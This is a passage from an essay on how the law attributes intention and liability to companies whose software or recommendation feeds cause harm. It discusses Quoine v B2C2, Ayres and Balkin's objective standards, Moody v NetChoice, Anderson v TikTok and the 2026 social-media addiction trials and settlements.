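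Even Gordon and Edelman may differ about which systems count. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company, while Gordon allowed that a system may grow out of practice. Bant prefers Gordon's version, since otherwise executives could protect a company by making sure they never heard about its practices. The difference would matter in the case of the engineer who gave finished videos extra weight and left without recording why. Six years of rankings might be enough to make that weight part of the company's system on Gordon's version, but on Edelman's a court might first ask who had approved it.

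Bant treats software as part of such a system and denies that it is an agent. To find out what a company wants from an automated process, she would look at the process's default settings and at what the company does when things go wrong. If an app autoplays the next video for fifteen-year-old users, and nobody changes this after doctors complain, she would count both facts as evidence of what the company intends.

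This works well for settings that someone chose but is harder to apply to what a model has learned. The company could run its feed successfully without knowing about the link between mild and strict diet videos, so Bant's presumption of knowledge doesn't obviously cover that link.

A failure to change a system can also show less than Bant suggests. Her cook dirties the kitchen every time he bakes. He knows this and never changes the recipe to prevent it, but he doesn't bake in order to have a dirty kitchen. A company that leaves a harmful feed alone may likewise be tolerating an effect it doesn't want. Bant partly allows for this, because she separates whether a company intended its conduct from whether it intended the results. In the college's case, the difference was small. Its income depended on keeping students whom the old safeguards would have removed, so their enrolment was a means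 to the money and not merely a side effect.

### The programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for a human mind instead. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), both sides of a series of trades had been computer programs. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its own pricing program off from outside market data, and offers on the exchange dried up. B2C2's software then fell back on a price that its programmer had written in for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04, so B2C2 sold at roughly

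10 ÷ 0.04 = 250

times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades while they were happening, so the court asked what the programmer had known or had in mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not set the price expecting that somebody would trade at it only by mistake, and it decided for B2C2 on this point by four judges to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on discovering such prices, and almost any trader would have suspected an error.

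The majority could rely on the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, and it did only what he had written. If a court applied the same test to the girl's feed, it would ask engineers what they had in mind when they wrote the ranking code, and they could truthfully say that they had never thought about dieting. The court would then find no relevant knowledge, though another department of the company might have had reports of the problem. The case concerned mistakes in contracts, and the trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat more autonomous programs, so it would be wrong to read the case as a general rule for systems that learn.

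### Standards that need no intention

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think it is usually unnecessary to search for a mind in such cases. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they warn that if liability depends on intention and software has none, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with software. American public figures, for example, can win a defamation case only by showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. If a chatbot falsely accuses a senator of a crime, the chatbot has no knowledge that the accusation is false, and its makers may never have seen it.

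Ayres and Balkin compare an AI system to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf. They think the people and companies that design and use the system should answer for it and be held to objective standards. The law could require reasonable care, or make these people and companies pay for certain harms whether or not they were careful. It could also presume that they intended whatever a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen.

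The presumption is close to Sidgwick's proposal to count every foreseen consequence as intended. Calling it a presumption about intention is misleading, because it has little to do with what anyone was aiming for. Reasonable care is the clearer standard. In the girl's case, a court would ask how likely such harm was, how serious it would be, and what it would have cost to check the feeds of users under eighteen.

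An objective standard still requires someone to decide what is reasonable, which is difficult when all the large video apps work in much the same way. It also treats a company that overlooked the girl the same as one that discovered that anxious teenagers watch for longer and set out to find more of them. The law can reflect that difference by making intention relevant only to the severity of the punishment.

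### Whether a recommendation is the company's own speech

American courts have also had to decide whose choice a recommendation is in cases about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, so companies that want to resist regulation have argued that ranking posts is expression. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for further analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform that compiles a feed according to its own content standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does.

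The majority left open how to treat a feed that responds only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about such cases. If managers decide to remove a certain kind of post and software carries out the decision, the choice is theirs. But Barrett doubted that a human being makes a constitutionally protected expressive choice when a platform shows each person whatever an algorithm predicts she will like, or when its owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which ones those are.

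Her doubt applies to the girl's feed. Somebody at the company chose to predict viewing time, but no one chose the fifth diet video on a Tuesday night or even had an opinion about it. That is a good reason to be cautious about calling the selection the company's message. However, a ranking formula's weights can still express a policy, and it would be artificial to protect that policy when engineers write the feed by hand but not when they train it to follow the same policy.

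A few weeks later, a federal appeals court applied *Moody* against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after imitating a dangerous challenge in a video that TikTok had recommended to her. Her mother sued TikTok, which relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), the court reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, the recommendation was TikTok's speech as well as the user's, and Section 230 did not protect it. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

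The two rulings make it difficult for a company to call its feed its own speech when a state tries to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sues. But the mother's claim in *Anderson* also depended on the feed being the company's own speech. If Barrett's doubt is justified and some rankings express nothing, the court's reasoning wouldn't apply to them. In 2025 another appeals court took a different view, holding in *M.P. v Meta* that Section 230 covered a claim about Facebook's recommendations.

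None of these courts had to find that a platform intended harm, because something can be a company's own speech even if the company didn't intend the consequences. For example, if a newspaper prints a photograph of the wrong mushroom beside a recipe, the photograph is the newspaper's own speech, even though the newspaper didn't intend to poison anyone.

### The trials over addictive design

Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies on the different ground that the design of their apps is itself harmful. Many of the complaints allege that the companies knowingly set out to addict children. Asianet Newsable's *Meta, Snap Reportedly Face New US Trial Over Youth Social Media Addiction* reports more than 3,000 cases in a Los Angeles state court and more than 3,800 in federal court in California. Courts pick a few of these as "bellwethers", test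 trials whose results help the parties settle the rest.

Only one of the individual test cases had reached a verdict by early November 2026. The plaintiff was a young woman named Kaley, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta.

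She could win compensation without proving that either company intended to harm or addict her. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, her lawyers had to show that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not its sole cause. Meta pointed to her troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause.

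To award punitive damages, the jurors also had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". California's Civil Code defines malice to include despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, as well as conduct meant to injure. The jurors could therefore have thought of the companies as Bratman thinks of the pilot who bombs the factory knowing what will happen to the school next door. The verdict is evidence that they saw more than carelessness, but not that they thought Meta wanted Kaley to suffer.

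Because of Section 230, the judge told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, so they considered features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The same instruction would be a serious obstacle for the girl in the example, because her lawyers would have to show that these features made her ill whatever the videos were about. Her real complaint is that the feed chose diet videos, and she would need a court that followed *Anderson* to pursue it.

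State governments have made stronger claims about intention, but no court has given a final ruling on them. In the federal litigation, several states alleged that Meta had deliberately made its products addictive. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a judge rejected Meta's attempt to end the case before trial. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that four of the states were to go first with claims under their consumer-protection laws, alongside claims by 29 states that Meta had illegally collected children's data. Consumer-protection laws generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and many don't require proof of an intention to harm.

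Meta settled on 26 August, several days into the trial. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the sum at 17.1 billion dollars, while other reports say up to 18 billion. The Pulse of NH's *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to set time limits for young users and hide like counts. A company can therefore redesign its feed without anyone having established what it intended the old design to do.

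New Mexico brought its own case, and in March a jury there ordered Meta to pay 375 million dollars for breaking state laws that protect children. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) puts the combined penalty at 942 million dollars.

A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, was due to begin in November. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs. Meta settled with the second after jury selection had started (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026), and Snap, the last defendant, then settled too. The next test trials should begin in March 2027 (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). School districts have had mixed results. The first district chosen for a federal trial settled with all the companies, but a California appeals court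 refused in November to revive the negligence and nuisance claims of four others (Curley, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

Kaley's verdict may still be overturned on appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta is appealing. Meta argues that Section 230 should have barred her claims from the start, so the appeal court could decide the case without ruling on what Meta knew or intended.
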